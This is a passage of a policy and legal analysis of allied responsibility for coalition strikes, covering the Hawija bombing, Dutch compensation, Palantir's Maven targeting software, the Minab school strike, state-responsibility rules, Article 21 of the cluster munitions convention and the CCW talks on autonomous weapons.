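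The Dutch also depended on their ally for the investigation. Coalition rules allowed each country to investigate its own strikes, but the Americans investigated this one alone. The red-card holders explained that the Netherlands lacked the intelligence sources to do it properly.

### Did another ally refuse?

In March 2020 Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, reported that at least one other coalition country had refused to bomb the factory, citing an unnamed senior military official who was not Dutch. The report implied that this country, unlike the Netherlands, had judged the risk to civilians too high. The Dutch minister said she knew of no such refusal.

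The Sorgdrager commission considered the report implausible. Once planners had chosen Small Diameter Bombs, they could offer the mission only to the Netherlands or the United States. At the earlier meeting on 28 May, countries said in general terms which targets they might accept, and nobody had yet asked any of them to attack this one.

These are good reasons to doubt that an ally turned down the final plan, but weaker reasons to doubt that one objected to an earlier version. The commission thought it very likely that the plan presented on 28 May still involved the heavier bombs and a daytime attack. One of the Dutch red-card holders suggested that some countries might have asked for a smaller weapon at that point, and that this started the rumour. An official from one of those countries might well describe such a request as a refusal. The claim has a single anonymous source and no supporting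 document, so the question remains open.

### Would better information have changed the outcome?

The commission mainly concluded that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives in the warehouses. It also held that both the Americans and the Dutch should have known that people lived in the industrial area. It judged that General Terry knowingly took a risk by going ahead despite limited intelligence and a neighbourhood close by. He gave great weight to the many civilians in Iraq who had been killed by car bombs from such factories.

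The commission found that the Dutch officers in Qatar had acted carefully when they moved the attack to midnight. But it also found that the Netherlands had knowingly taken a risk by sending them without a lawyer or an intelligence specialist, even though the United States had told it what staff it would need.

A fuller Dutch team might not have refused the mission. The Americans did not know how much explosive was in the warehouses, so their complete file would not have given the quantity. An intelligence officer might still have noticed that nobody had estimated it, that the analysts had seen little of what went on inside the compound, and that there were homes nearby. That alone could have justified a refusal. A lawyer might have asked why the estimate for a bomb factory did not account for the explosives inside.

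Even if the Dutch had refused the mission, the Americans could have flown it themselves once they had aircraft to spare, because they had the same bombs. To protect the people of Hawija, the Dutch would also have had to persuade General Terry.

The Netherlands had changed its rules before the commission reported, and its red-card holders must now ask for relevant intelligence. This should make it harder for a government to say afterwards that nobody told it. But an ally can still decline to answer, and an officer without specialist help may not know what to ask for. The rule will work best if the officer treats a missing answer as a reason to refuse the strike. The United States instead stopped using numerical limits on expected civilian deaths in 2018, partly because of a recommendation in its own investigation of Hawija. An American defence spokesman said the limits had been neither effective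 nor useful.

### "Responsible but not liable"

The Dutch government accepts that its aircraft carried out the strike and has apologised for the deaths, but it denies that it owes the victims anything. In the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), sent to parliament on 19 May, defence minister Dilan Yeşilgöz wrote that when Dutch forces carry out a legitimate act of war, the Netherlands is responsible for the consequences but not liable for them. The government considers the strike lawful under the law of war.

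The Dutch government uses "responsible" in a weaker sense than the law of state responsibility, which applies only if the strike was unlawful. The government means roughly that the strike was its own act and that it has to account for it to parliament and the public.

Much therefore depends on whether the strike was lawful, which depends heavily on what the attackers knew. The law of war prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This test uses the harm the attackers expected, even if the actual harm is far greater. Suppose one ally prepares an incomplete file and estimates that no civilians will die, and another ally relies on it in good faith. The second ally can then say that it expected no deaths, and the first may say that it did not know about the explosives either, so dozens of people can die without any state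 owing compensation.

Judging commanders by what they knew makes sense, because nobody can act on facts that emerge later. But attackers must also take feasible precautions, including trying to find out who and what is near the target. A state has a weaker claim to have taken those precautions if it leaves its red-card holders without the staff to check a target file.

The government has offered help to the town instead of paying individuals. According to the minister's letter, it spent nearly €4.5 million on two projects, which it completed in 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 it promised about €10 million for further projects, and a year later it was still working out how to spend the money. The minister's predecessor, Ruben Brekelmans, visited Hawija in January 2026 to hear what people there needed, and apologised in person.

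Yeşilgöz gave two further reasons for not paying individuals. She argued that payments would lead victims of future lawful strikes to expect the same. She also argued that, more than ten years after the strike, it is almost impossible to establish who suffered what loss, or to exclude former supporters of Islamic State, which parliament has demanded.

Individual payments would be difficult in practice, partly because the government stayed silent until 2019. In April 2026 the television programme *BOOS* and the investigative platform Investico reported that there was enough information to identify individual victims. The minister replied that her ministry had not looked into individual files because it had already decided against individual payments. So the government has not tested its claim that such payments would be unworkable. According to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen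 individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026), she again refused to change course in a debate on 25 June 2026, although a large part of parliament, including two of the governing parties, was open to individual payments.

### The survivors' suit

By November 2019, weeks after the Dutch role became public, 28 survivors and relatives had approached the Dutch lawyer Liesbeth Zegveld. In October 2023 the district court in The Hague heard from eleven victims who want it to hold the state liable, including the mayor of Hawija (DutchNews, 2023). Another, Kurdi Fahdil Mutlak, said every door and window in the house had broken in the explosion, which killed his daughter.

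In a 2024 interim judgment, the court did not decide whether the state was liable, but suggested that it release more documents about the strike. PAX welcomed this, and argued that armed forces should not escape blame by claiming, without evidence, that they acted lawfully. It also took the ruling as a sign that the Netherlands could no longer deflect responsibility to its allies, and would need full access to the information behind targeting decisions. This reading goes further than the court's suggestion about documents. Still, if the state has to prove that it took proper care, it will struggle because it was never allowed to see the full file.

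The case was still pending when Yeşilgöz wrote to parliament in May 2026, and no final judgment appears to have followed by early December. The court must decide whether the consequences of the strike result from unlawful conduct by the Dutch state. If so, the government loses its main argument against compensation. The Netherlands has previously paid individuals after losing in court, over Srebrenica and over fighting at Chora in Afghanistan.

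### The strikes in Mosul

The Netherlands took a different approach to two strikes in Mosul, Iraq. In September 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed two villas that the coalition had identified as an Islamic State headquarters. The site was a home, and the strike killed four civilians. In 2018, the Dutch government told parliament that the coalition's intelligence had been wrong and that the pilots had seen nothing to suggest the error. The Netherlands later paid compensation for this strike and offered it for a March 2016 strike that also followed faulty coalition intelligence.

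The distinction between responsible and liable does not explain why the Mosul victims fared better, since Bijleveld told parliament in November 2019 that the Netherlands had acted lawfully in both Hawija and Mosul, yet the government compensated only the Mosul victims. A more likely explanation is the kind of mistake. The coalition was right that the warehouses in Hawija were a bomb factory but badly misjudged the danger around them, whereas the villas in Mosul were not a military target. It was also much easier to identify the relatives of four people than to establish the losses of a whole town. Neither difference would matter much to a family in Hawija whose house collapsed. The Mosul payments also weaken the argument about precedent, because the government had already paid individuals after a strike it considered lawful.

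It is unclear whether the United States contributed to any of the Dutch payments. The coalition had no common policy on claims, and the Sorgdrager commission noted that each member handled them on its own. Dutch ministers at first told Iraqi victims to apply to the Iraqi authorities. Without a common policy, a state that drops the bombs has no agreed way to recover money from the ally whose intelligence was wrong.

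## Maven: one American targeting system used by many allies

The Dutch officers who approved the Hawija strike relied on a target file built by American analysts, and the Dutch could see only part of it. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts much of the material for such files on one screen. An ally with full access could check a target better than the Dutch could in 2015. But the software also lets a small staff propose far more targets than one national officer can review.

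### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The main problem was that drones and satellites collected more data than people could review. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said staff had spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

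Suppose a drone films a lorry that carries a missile launcher. CSIS, a Washington think tank, pieced together roughly these steps from public demonstrations and Palantir's documents:

1. Maven takes in the video along with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in pictures, finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
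3. The launcher appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilians.
4. The user selects it as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

A large language model lets analysts ask questions about all this material in ordinary English. It can also summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

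Fixed targets, such as a naval base, usually come from a list that analysts have compiled over years. Maven can still rank them and help match them with weapons, but it relies on whatever the list contains.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is the best-known measure of Maven's effect, but it comes from exercises and compares staff and output, so it is not evidence that the smaller team made fewer mistakes.

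Every American combatant command had Maven licences by early 2026. CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites five people who said Israel's military also uses Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* notes that Central Command has reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen.

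These users do not all work on one shared system. NATO runs its own copy, and the Washington Post could not establish how far American and Israeli forces used a common system against Iran. American secrecy rules still determine how much of an American file an ally can see. Maven includes a tool that tracks those rules, processes requests for disclosure and sends approved material to partners' networks. This tool could be the most useful part of the software for a red-card holder, provided the United States approves the release in time.

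### What NATO can control in its own version

NATO finalised its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after formally identifying the need, and did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. The officers in charge told SIGNAL Media, for *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, that the system had full security accreditation on classified networks by June 2026 and has more than 10,000 users. NATO's version need not use the same language models as the American one. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, a set of NATO slides by Gustave, lists models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta as deployed.

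NATO's version can enforce some national restrictions on data. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, gave the example of a state that supplies an image marked "not for targeting". A tag in the file keeps the image out of the targeting screens so that nobody uses it by mistake. Gustave's slides also show permissions that depend on both the user and the data item.

A caveat on missions is harder to encode. If a country's jets may not bomb power stations, the software has to identify the target as a power station and detect that the planner is about to assign those jets to it. Tags could probably handle this, but neither Lubecke nor Gustave described such a rule, or a step at which a red-card holder records a refusal.

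They also did not explain who sets the system's thresholds. A threshold might be the minimum confidence score at which the computer-vision model marks an object, or the age at which someone must recheck a record. Lowering the confidence threshold produces more proposed targets, including more false ones. Colonel Arnel David, the team's director, said that NATO controls all software revisions and updates, and Lubecke said that NATO's own data owners write the data rules. Neither said whether an individual member government could see a threshold or object to it.

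David called this arrangement "full sovereignty" because NATO owns the data and keeps it on its own servers. A Palantir employee added that NATO also owns the software. But an ally that wants to know why the system ranked one building above another would need the records of that ranking, the results of earlier tests and perhaps the source code. SIGNAL Media's interviews and Gustave's slides do not cover what individual allies may inspect. This gap matters because NATO is Palantir's customer, but member states may have to answer for the strikes.

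### What speed does to a veto

On the first day of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. By contrast, Dutch F-16s used weapons against Islamic State just over 2,100 times in 33 months, or about twice a day. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025) reports that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011.

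| Workload | Targets or weapon uses a day | Time for each, with one reviewer working round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch F-16s against Islamic State | About 2 | Over 11 hours |
| NATO in Libya, 2011 | 20 to 30 | 48 to 72 minutes |
| An ally assigned 5 per cent of 1,000 strikes | 50 | 29 minutes |
| United States against Iran, average over 38 days | About 340 | About 4 minutes |
| United States against Iran, first day | More than 1,000 | Less than 86 seconds |

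These averages come from simple division, and nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target. The United States had many reviewers and prepared much of its list before the war. If 20 people had divided the first day's targets, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

Red-card holders also review only their own state's part in a campaign, so the table includes an ally with a small share of the strikes. Half an hour is enough to read a file and spot an obvious problem, such as an attack planned for a time when people are outdoors, but rarely enough to get new satellite images or an answer from another country's intelligence service. An ally that supplies tankers or a busy air base may have much less time, because its contribution supports many more strikes.

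Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, argued that a war against a strong state would require NATO to hit hundreds of targets a day, and that governments should delegate authority in advance. He advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, but his military argument still deserves weight, because allied soldiers under artillery fire may die while their commanders wait for approval from a distant capital. Hart would keep tight control over strategic targets and relax it for tactical ones, in some cases with no person involved in the decision.

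Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggested that AI could also shorten the 72 hours that American planners now need to prepare a day's air missions. Those three days give allied governments time to object. With less time, governments would have to write more of their refusals into rules beforehand. For example, a government might let its officer automatically approve strikes on artillery in open country but require a person to study any strike on a building. That is reasonable as long as the database correctly identifies what is in the building.

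### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182.

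The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building beside the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. Within a week, the American military's early assessments also pointed to an American strike, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

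The site had also changed long before the war. The school had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base since 2015, and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

The explanation for the mistake rests largely on anonymous sources. Cohen's sources said senior commanders, in their hurry to provide targets, had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. They said this contributed directly to the strike. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school. The Washington Post's sources disagreed about what the planners thought they were hitting. One said they had identified the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

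Accounts conflict over AI's role in the school strike. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But a former senior defence official told the paper that the site had probably been on an American list for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed analysts for missing both the new walls in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That might be true of software set up to run such a search, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of the images.

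Both accounts could be partly right. Analysts may have left an old record uncorrected, and Maven may then have helped move it quickly through a very long list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, May 2026) describes Maven's general role in the campaign, which is much better documented than its role in this strike.

The Pentagon could clear up much of this, but by 26 November it had still not published the findings of its investigation. A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the investigation report in April, but Central Command kept it. Cohen's sources said leaders had also not ordered the usual full intelligence review. An American official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not directly accepted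 blame.

Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the strike a violation of the law of war because the military did not take all feasible precautions. The United Nations mission found grounds to believe that it was a war crime. If commanders did bypass warnings, the case that the military failed to take precautions is stronger than it was at Hawija, where the coalition overlooked the amount of explosives. A war crime also requires proof of a person's state of mind, which the unpublished interviews might help establish.

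No ally appears to have had a chance to refuse this strike. Israel denied any role, and two Israeli officials told the Washington Post that nobody had discussed the target with their military beforehand. Many targets in the campaign came from Israeli intelligence, but it is unclear whether this one did. Spain refused the use of its bases, and Britain did not agree to limited use of its own until the following day. Neither restriction would have stopped a missile that the navy could launch from a ship.

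### Palantir and Claude

Palantir says militaries are responsible for targeting decisions. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, said responsibility for how people use Maven's output must stay "with the military organisation". Asked about commanders who might press their staff to approve proposals without proper checks, he said that customers decide who may take which decision and that this is "not our role".

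This fits the law of state responsibility, but a supplier also influences decisions through the design of its software. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings about old intelligence appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is unclear whether this platform was Maven. Still, NATO's "not for targeting" tag shows that software can withhold an item completely, so a warning that commanders can bypass is a design choice. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they do not get them.

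Claude, Anthropic's language model, powered Maven's language tools when the war began. According to Albergotti, it scans and summarises documents for Maven's users and does not choose targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that Claude had apparently not been decisive in selecting the school. It is not known whether anyone used Claude on the Minab file.

Anthropic's disputed limits would probably not have prevented the strike. They forbid fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but American commanders say a person approves every target. The military also had other suppliers. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the government said in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres that it had used his AI to enable strikes on Iran.

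### Aid or assistance with data, bases or a model

Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* applies Article 16, the rule on aid or assistance, to a case much like Maven. One state uses AI to find possible targets and passes them to an ally, which is supposed to check them but attacks without adequate human approval. The first state can become responsible once it is aware of this, for example because the same kind of mistake keeps happening. Boutin thinks the same could apply to coalition members that know a partner's system produces biased results and let the partner carry on.

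Suppose an ally had supplied satellite images for the American target list before 28 February. It would not be responsible under Article 16 for the deaths in Minab unless it knew that commanders were bypassing warnings. An ally that sent more images in the autumn would be in a weaker position, because CNN had by then reported the warnings. It would still not be automatically responsible, since one known error does not establish a pattern and Central Command might have changed its procedures. But if the ally never asked, a court might treat that as wilful blindness. The Pentagon has withheld its findings, which also makes it harder for allies to know whether the problem continues.

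A state that lends a base usually knows less about individual targets than one that supplies coordinates, though its help may be just as important. The lending state would be at greatest risk if it agreed to particular missions after learning that the attacker did not check its targets. Limiting the permission, as Britain did, reduces the number of strikes a state assists, but does not protect a state that knows the permitted strikes are also unlawful.

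Suppose an ally's defence ministry supplies a computer-vision model that mistakes water tankers for fuel lorries. If the ministry maintains the model, it will receive error reports and may soon know that its partner is hitting civilian vehicles without checking. If it never looks at the model again after handing it over, it knows less and faces less legal risk under Article 16. This gives the ministry a perverse incentive to avoid the maintenance it would need to fix the mistake.

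Boutin pointed to other duties that reduce this incentive. States must ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, which arguably includes trying to stop a partner's violations, and this duty can cover violations a state should have known about. The Arms Trade Treaty, which restricts transfers of weapons and their parts, arguably covers some military AI. If a private company supplies the model, the company's home state must take reasonable steps to keep the company from violating human rights.

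### Shared testing and certification

In Boutin's view, a state that buys military AI must test whether its forces can use it lawfully, and neither technical complexity nor secrecy excuses not doing so. She recommended risk assessments, audits, certification and continued monitoring. If every NATO member tested Maven separately, they would repeat a lot of work, and small states might not have the specialists to do it. A shared test would help them, as long as each government could see the results and ask for tests that reflect its own legal position.

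NATO has a Data and AI Review Board, and Gustave's slides mention a framework for certification standards. But the board's work may have little effect. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, written around 2024, pointed out that NATO had no way to enforce AI standards on its members. Certificates could also go out of date quickly, since the software team reaches milestones in days or weeks, according to Lubecke.

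Certifying the software alone would probably not have saved the children in Minab. A program can pass every technical test and still display a ten-year-old record. Testing the whole process in an exercise would be more useful. Testers could add to the target list several former military sites that are now schools or clinics, and count how many the staff approve under time pressure. They could then repeat the exercise with software that blocks any target until someone has checked a recent image. The results would give allies evidence about whether a faster process is also safe.

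### European dependence on American software

Some Europeans worry more about who controls the underlying software than about what Maven proposes. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, discussed the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones. The United States calls it open source, but European manufacturers said they could not see substantial parts of the code, and the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution. European forces therefore could not check everything the program does or freely adapt it.

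American export rules can also give the United States a say over other countries' missions. When Britain and France supplied Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles to Ukraine, the mission-planning software and data fell under those rules. Ukraine therefore initially needed American approval to use the missiles against targets inside Russia, and it did not have that approval. A small American component was enough to restrict the whole weapon, so the United States could in effect veto strikes that involved no American forces, bases or aircraft.

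It is unclear how far this concern applies to NATO's Maven. NATO keeps the system on its own servers and decides when to update it, so the United States may not be able to switch it off remotely. But Palantir presumably still writes the updates, and without them the system would become less useful and less secure. European governments also remember that the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025.

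ECFR proposed that all participating governments should be able to read the source code of NATO's shared command systems, and that an independent multinational body should certify, manage and distribute them. It compared this arrangement with Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt but none controls. If the United States refuses, ECFR said, the European Union should build its own system with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine. It accepted that this would be expensive, and that no ally except Ukraine has connected its forces digitally on the American scale.

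Open code would make it easier for allies to inspect thresholds and build in their own caveats, but it would do less to reduce their dependence on American intelligence. A European officer using European software would still struggle to check a building in Minab if only the United States had recent pictures of it.

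## Treaty rules for allies with different obligations

A government can drop a national caveat at any time, but a treaty binds it until it formally withdraws. Allies that have joined different treaties therefore need to know what a treaty member may do when working alongside a state that has not joined. Article 21 of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets out what is allowed for cluster munitions.

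A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many smaller bombs. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons, or assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. Sarens counted 111 member states in *Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, but the United States and Russia have not joined. Most NATO countries are members, so the drafters had to decide whether officers from member states could still serve in American-led operations.

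The general law of state responsibility would not have settled whether an ally could assist an American cluster strike, because its rule on aid or assistance covers only help with a wrongful act. Such a strike on a military target may break no rule that binds the United States, in which case any restriction on the ally has to come from the ban on assistance in the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

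### What Article 21 requires and permits

Members must encourage other states to join the convention, tell the governments they fight beside what the convention requires of members, and make their "best efforts" to discourage those governments from using cluster munitions. In return, members and their soldiers may cooperate militarily and conduct operations with states that might use the weapon.

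Even with this permission, a member may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, and it may not stockpile, transfer or use them itself. It also may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munitions.

Members disagree about how strongly they must object. In 2015 they drafted a declaration that condemned any use "by any actor". Australia, Canada, Lithuania and the United Kingdom entered reservations, arguing that such absolute condemnation was incompatible with Article 21, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic (2022). (Lithuania left the convention in 2025.) Article 36, a British disarmament group, pointed out that the members' 2015 action plan called for condemning documented use "in conformity with Article 21". The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Treaty obligations* also urges strong condemnation.

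The four governments' legal argument looks weak, because permission to fight beside an ally does not imply a duty to keep quiet about its weapons, and the same article requires members to discourage their use. Their argument about method is stronger, since a private warning before a campaign might change an ally's plans more than a public rebuke during it, and "best efforts" allows either. But outsiders can't check whether a government ever gave a private warning.

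### One request for air support

Suppose a Dutch officer works in a joint headquarters with American colleagues. Dutch troops come under fire from a rocket launcher in a field, and only American jets can reach it in time. The officer could ask for help in several ways.

| The officer's request | Does the convention allow it? |
|---|---|
| Destroy the launcher, with the Americans choosing the weapon | Yes, even though they might choose a cluster bomb |
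| Destroy the launcher, but not with cluster munitions | Yes, and the request also helps to discourage their use |
| Drop cluster bombs, although an American commander has the final say on weapons | Members and campaigners disagree |
| Drop cluster bombs, after the Americans have left the choice entirely to the officer | No |

The parties disagree about the third request because they disagree about whether the forbidden acts in Article 21 form a complete list. Canada says they do. A Canadian official explained to parliament, in testimony republished on openparliament.ca, that the negotiators had worried about a soldier who simply calls for air or artillery support, receives a cluster strike from an ally, and is then accused of having requested it. They added the words about exclusive control to protect that soldier. On the Canadian reading, the Dutch officer may ask for cluster bombs by name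 as long as an American makes the final choice.

Another witness, also on openparliament.ca, read the article more narrowly. The witness argued that soldiers should be able to call in an ally's strike without any guarantee about the weapon, but should lose that protection if they exercise "effective control" over the tactical decisions that follow. The witness thought clause 11 of Canada's bill to implement the convention contained much broader exceptions than this reading required.

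The narrower reading better fits what worried the negotiators. A soldier under fire who asks only for help needs protection from prosecution, but an officer who asks for the banned weapon by name is encouraging its use, which another part of the convention forbids. The choice of test matters even more for a senior officer. A Dutch deputy commander who signs an order that includes American cluster bombs may well have effective control over the strike, but hardly exclusive control.

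Neither test easily accounts for what the officer knows. If the officer knows that every jet on call carries only cluster bombs, asking for one to "destroy the launcher" is in practice a request for cluster bombs. But the request is not express, so Article 21 does not clearly forbid it.

### Foreign stocks on a member's territory

Article 21 does not address whether a member may let an ally keep cluster munitions at a base on its soil or fly them through its airspace.

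Governments that think so rely on two pieces of wording. Under Article 21, a member may not "itself" stockpile or transfer the weapons, which seems to leave room for somebody else's stocks. The convention also defines a transfer as involving a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement across a border, and American bombs that pass through an airfield in American hands do not change owner. Australia accepted this reading in its 2012 legislation, which lets visiting forces from non-member states keep cluster munitions at bases there.

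Campaigners and many other members answer that providing a warehouse assists stockpiling, which the convention bans. They can also point to Article 9, which requires members to prevent and suppress prohibited activity on territory under their jurisdiction or control. A depot that stands for decades in peacetime is also hard to describe as a military operation.

Britain's dealings with the United States show how a host can use the ambiguity. A leaked American diplomatic cable, which the *Guardian* published in December 2010, records talks between the two governments in May 2009, before Britain ratified the convention. British officials wanted American stocks to leave British territory by 2013, including Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a large American base, but they were willing to allow temporary exceptions for particular missions. One official suggested finalising the arrangement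 only after parliament had dealt with the treaty, so that the exceptions would not complicate the debate. The Foreign Office later denied that it had misled parliament, and Britain said in 2010 that no foreign stocks remained on its territory.

The stricter reading seems right for permanent depots, mainly because of Article 9. The case is closer for an aircraft that stops to refuel during a joint operation, since Article 21 expressly permits such operations. Either way, the British government knew what it was being asked to host. It could set a deadline for removing the bombs and check that they had gone.

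### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. States add separate protocols on particular weapons to the treaty, and each protocol binds only the states that join it.

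The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a binding protocol. Under the consensus rule, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, the conference told the treaty's group of government experts to write an "instrument" by 2028 and to recommend then whether it should be binding. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

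This is a small step forward, because the group's previous task was only to draft possible elements of an instrument. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that follows the conference documents closely, shows how far apart the opening proposals were. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a text more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting.

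A large majority of states support binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count during the conference, although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting an instrument or open to negotiating one. In October a UN General Assembly committee, which doesn't need consensus, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

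The frustrated majority could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the cluster munitions treaty. Hulme (2009) describes that process in the subtitle of *The 2008 Cluster Munitions Convention* as "Stepping outside the CCW framework (again)". Such a treaty would probably not include the United States, and US allies that joined would need something like Article 21.

### How allies differ over human control

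NATO members already disagree about new rules. In September 2025, France, Germany and twelve other NATO states joined a statement by 42 countries that the draft elements were ready for negotiation, but Britain did not (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). A year later, Britain welcomed the experts' final report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

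Almost everyone endorses some form of human control, but governments mean different things by it. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Russia also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the agreed text should not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones.

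Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any rocket launcher it recognises. Turkey might well consider that enough control, since a person authorised the area, the time and the type of target, but a government that wants a person to judge each attack would not.

The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said of a similar case in September that an attack can fall outside the group's definition of an autonomous weapon if the attackers have themselves picked out a particular formation, because that counts as a specific group of targets. The definition does cover an attack in which they name only a category, such as launchers, and the system decides which ones to hit. Maven, as American commanders describe its use, would fall outside the definition because a person approves each target. A protocol based on this definition would therefore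 not help an ally worried about a decision-support system, however little time people have to check its proposals.

### Does any draft cover joint operations?

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, has no clause on joint operations with states outside the agreement. It also lacks a general ban on helping another state use the weapons, the kind of ban that made Article 21 necessary in the cluster munitions treaty. The nearest provisions would require states not to transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and to prevent violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. The draft encourages states to share their practices for legal reviews of new weapons voluntarily, subject to secrecy. The chair's September summary of the final elements does not mention joint operations either.

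The omission matters little as long as the text mostly restates existing law. Coalition partners already have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether or not they sign a new document. The omission would leave a gap if some allies accepted a new ban and others refused it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has proposed two rules that could have this effect. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, rather than a house that fighters happen to occupy. If the Netherlands accepted both rules and the United States neither, a Dutch officer could face the rocket-launcher problem again, this time with an American drone that can select individual fighters as targets.

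### How far Article 21 would transfer

The duty to notify allies and discourage them would carry over easily, and so would the permission to keep working together. Many NATO governments would probably insist on that permission before signing anything. The limits on it are harder to copy.

Members of the cluster munitions treaty must report the types and quantities of their stocks, and lot numbers where possible. An officer can find a banned bomb by name in a strike plan. But a drone may have two modes, one in which an operator confirms each target and one in which the drone chooses, and it looks the same in both. The operator might switch modes in flight, for example because the enemy has jammed the radio link. An ally watching video of a launcher exploding cannot tell whether the operator or the drone selected it.

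The expert group's definition could help because, according to the chair, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. States could therefore at least list the systems that have an autonomous mode, and the Dutch officer would know which American drones to ask about. The list would not show whether a drone was in autonomous mode on a given day, and a software update could add that mode to a drone that was not listed.

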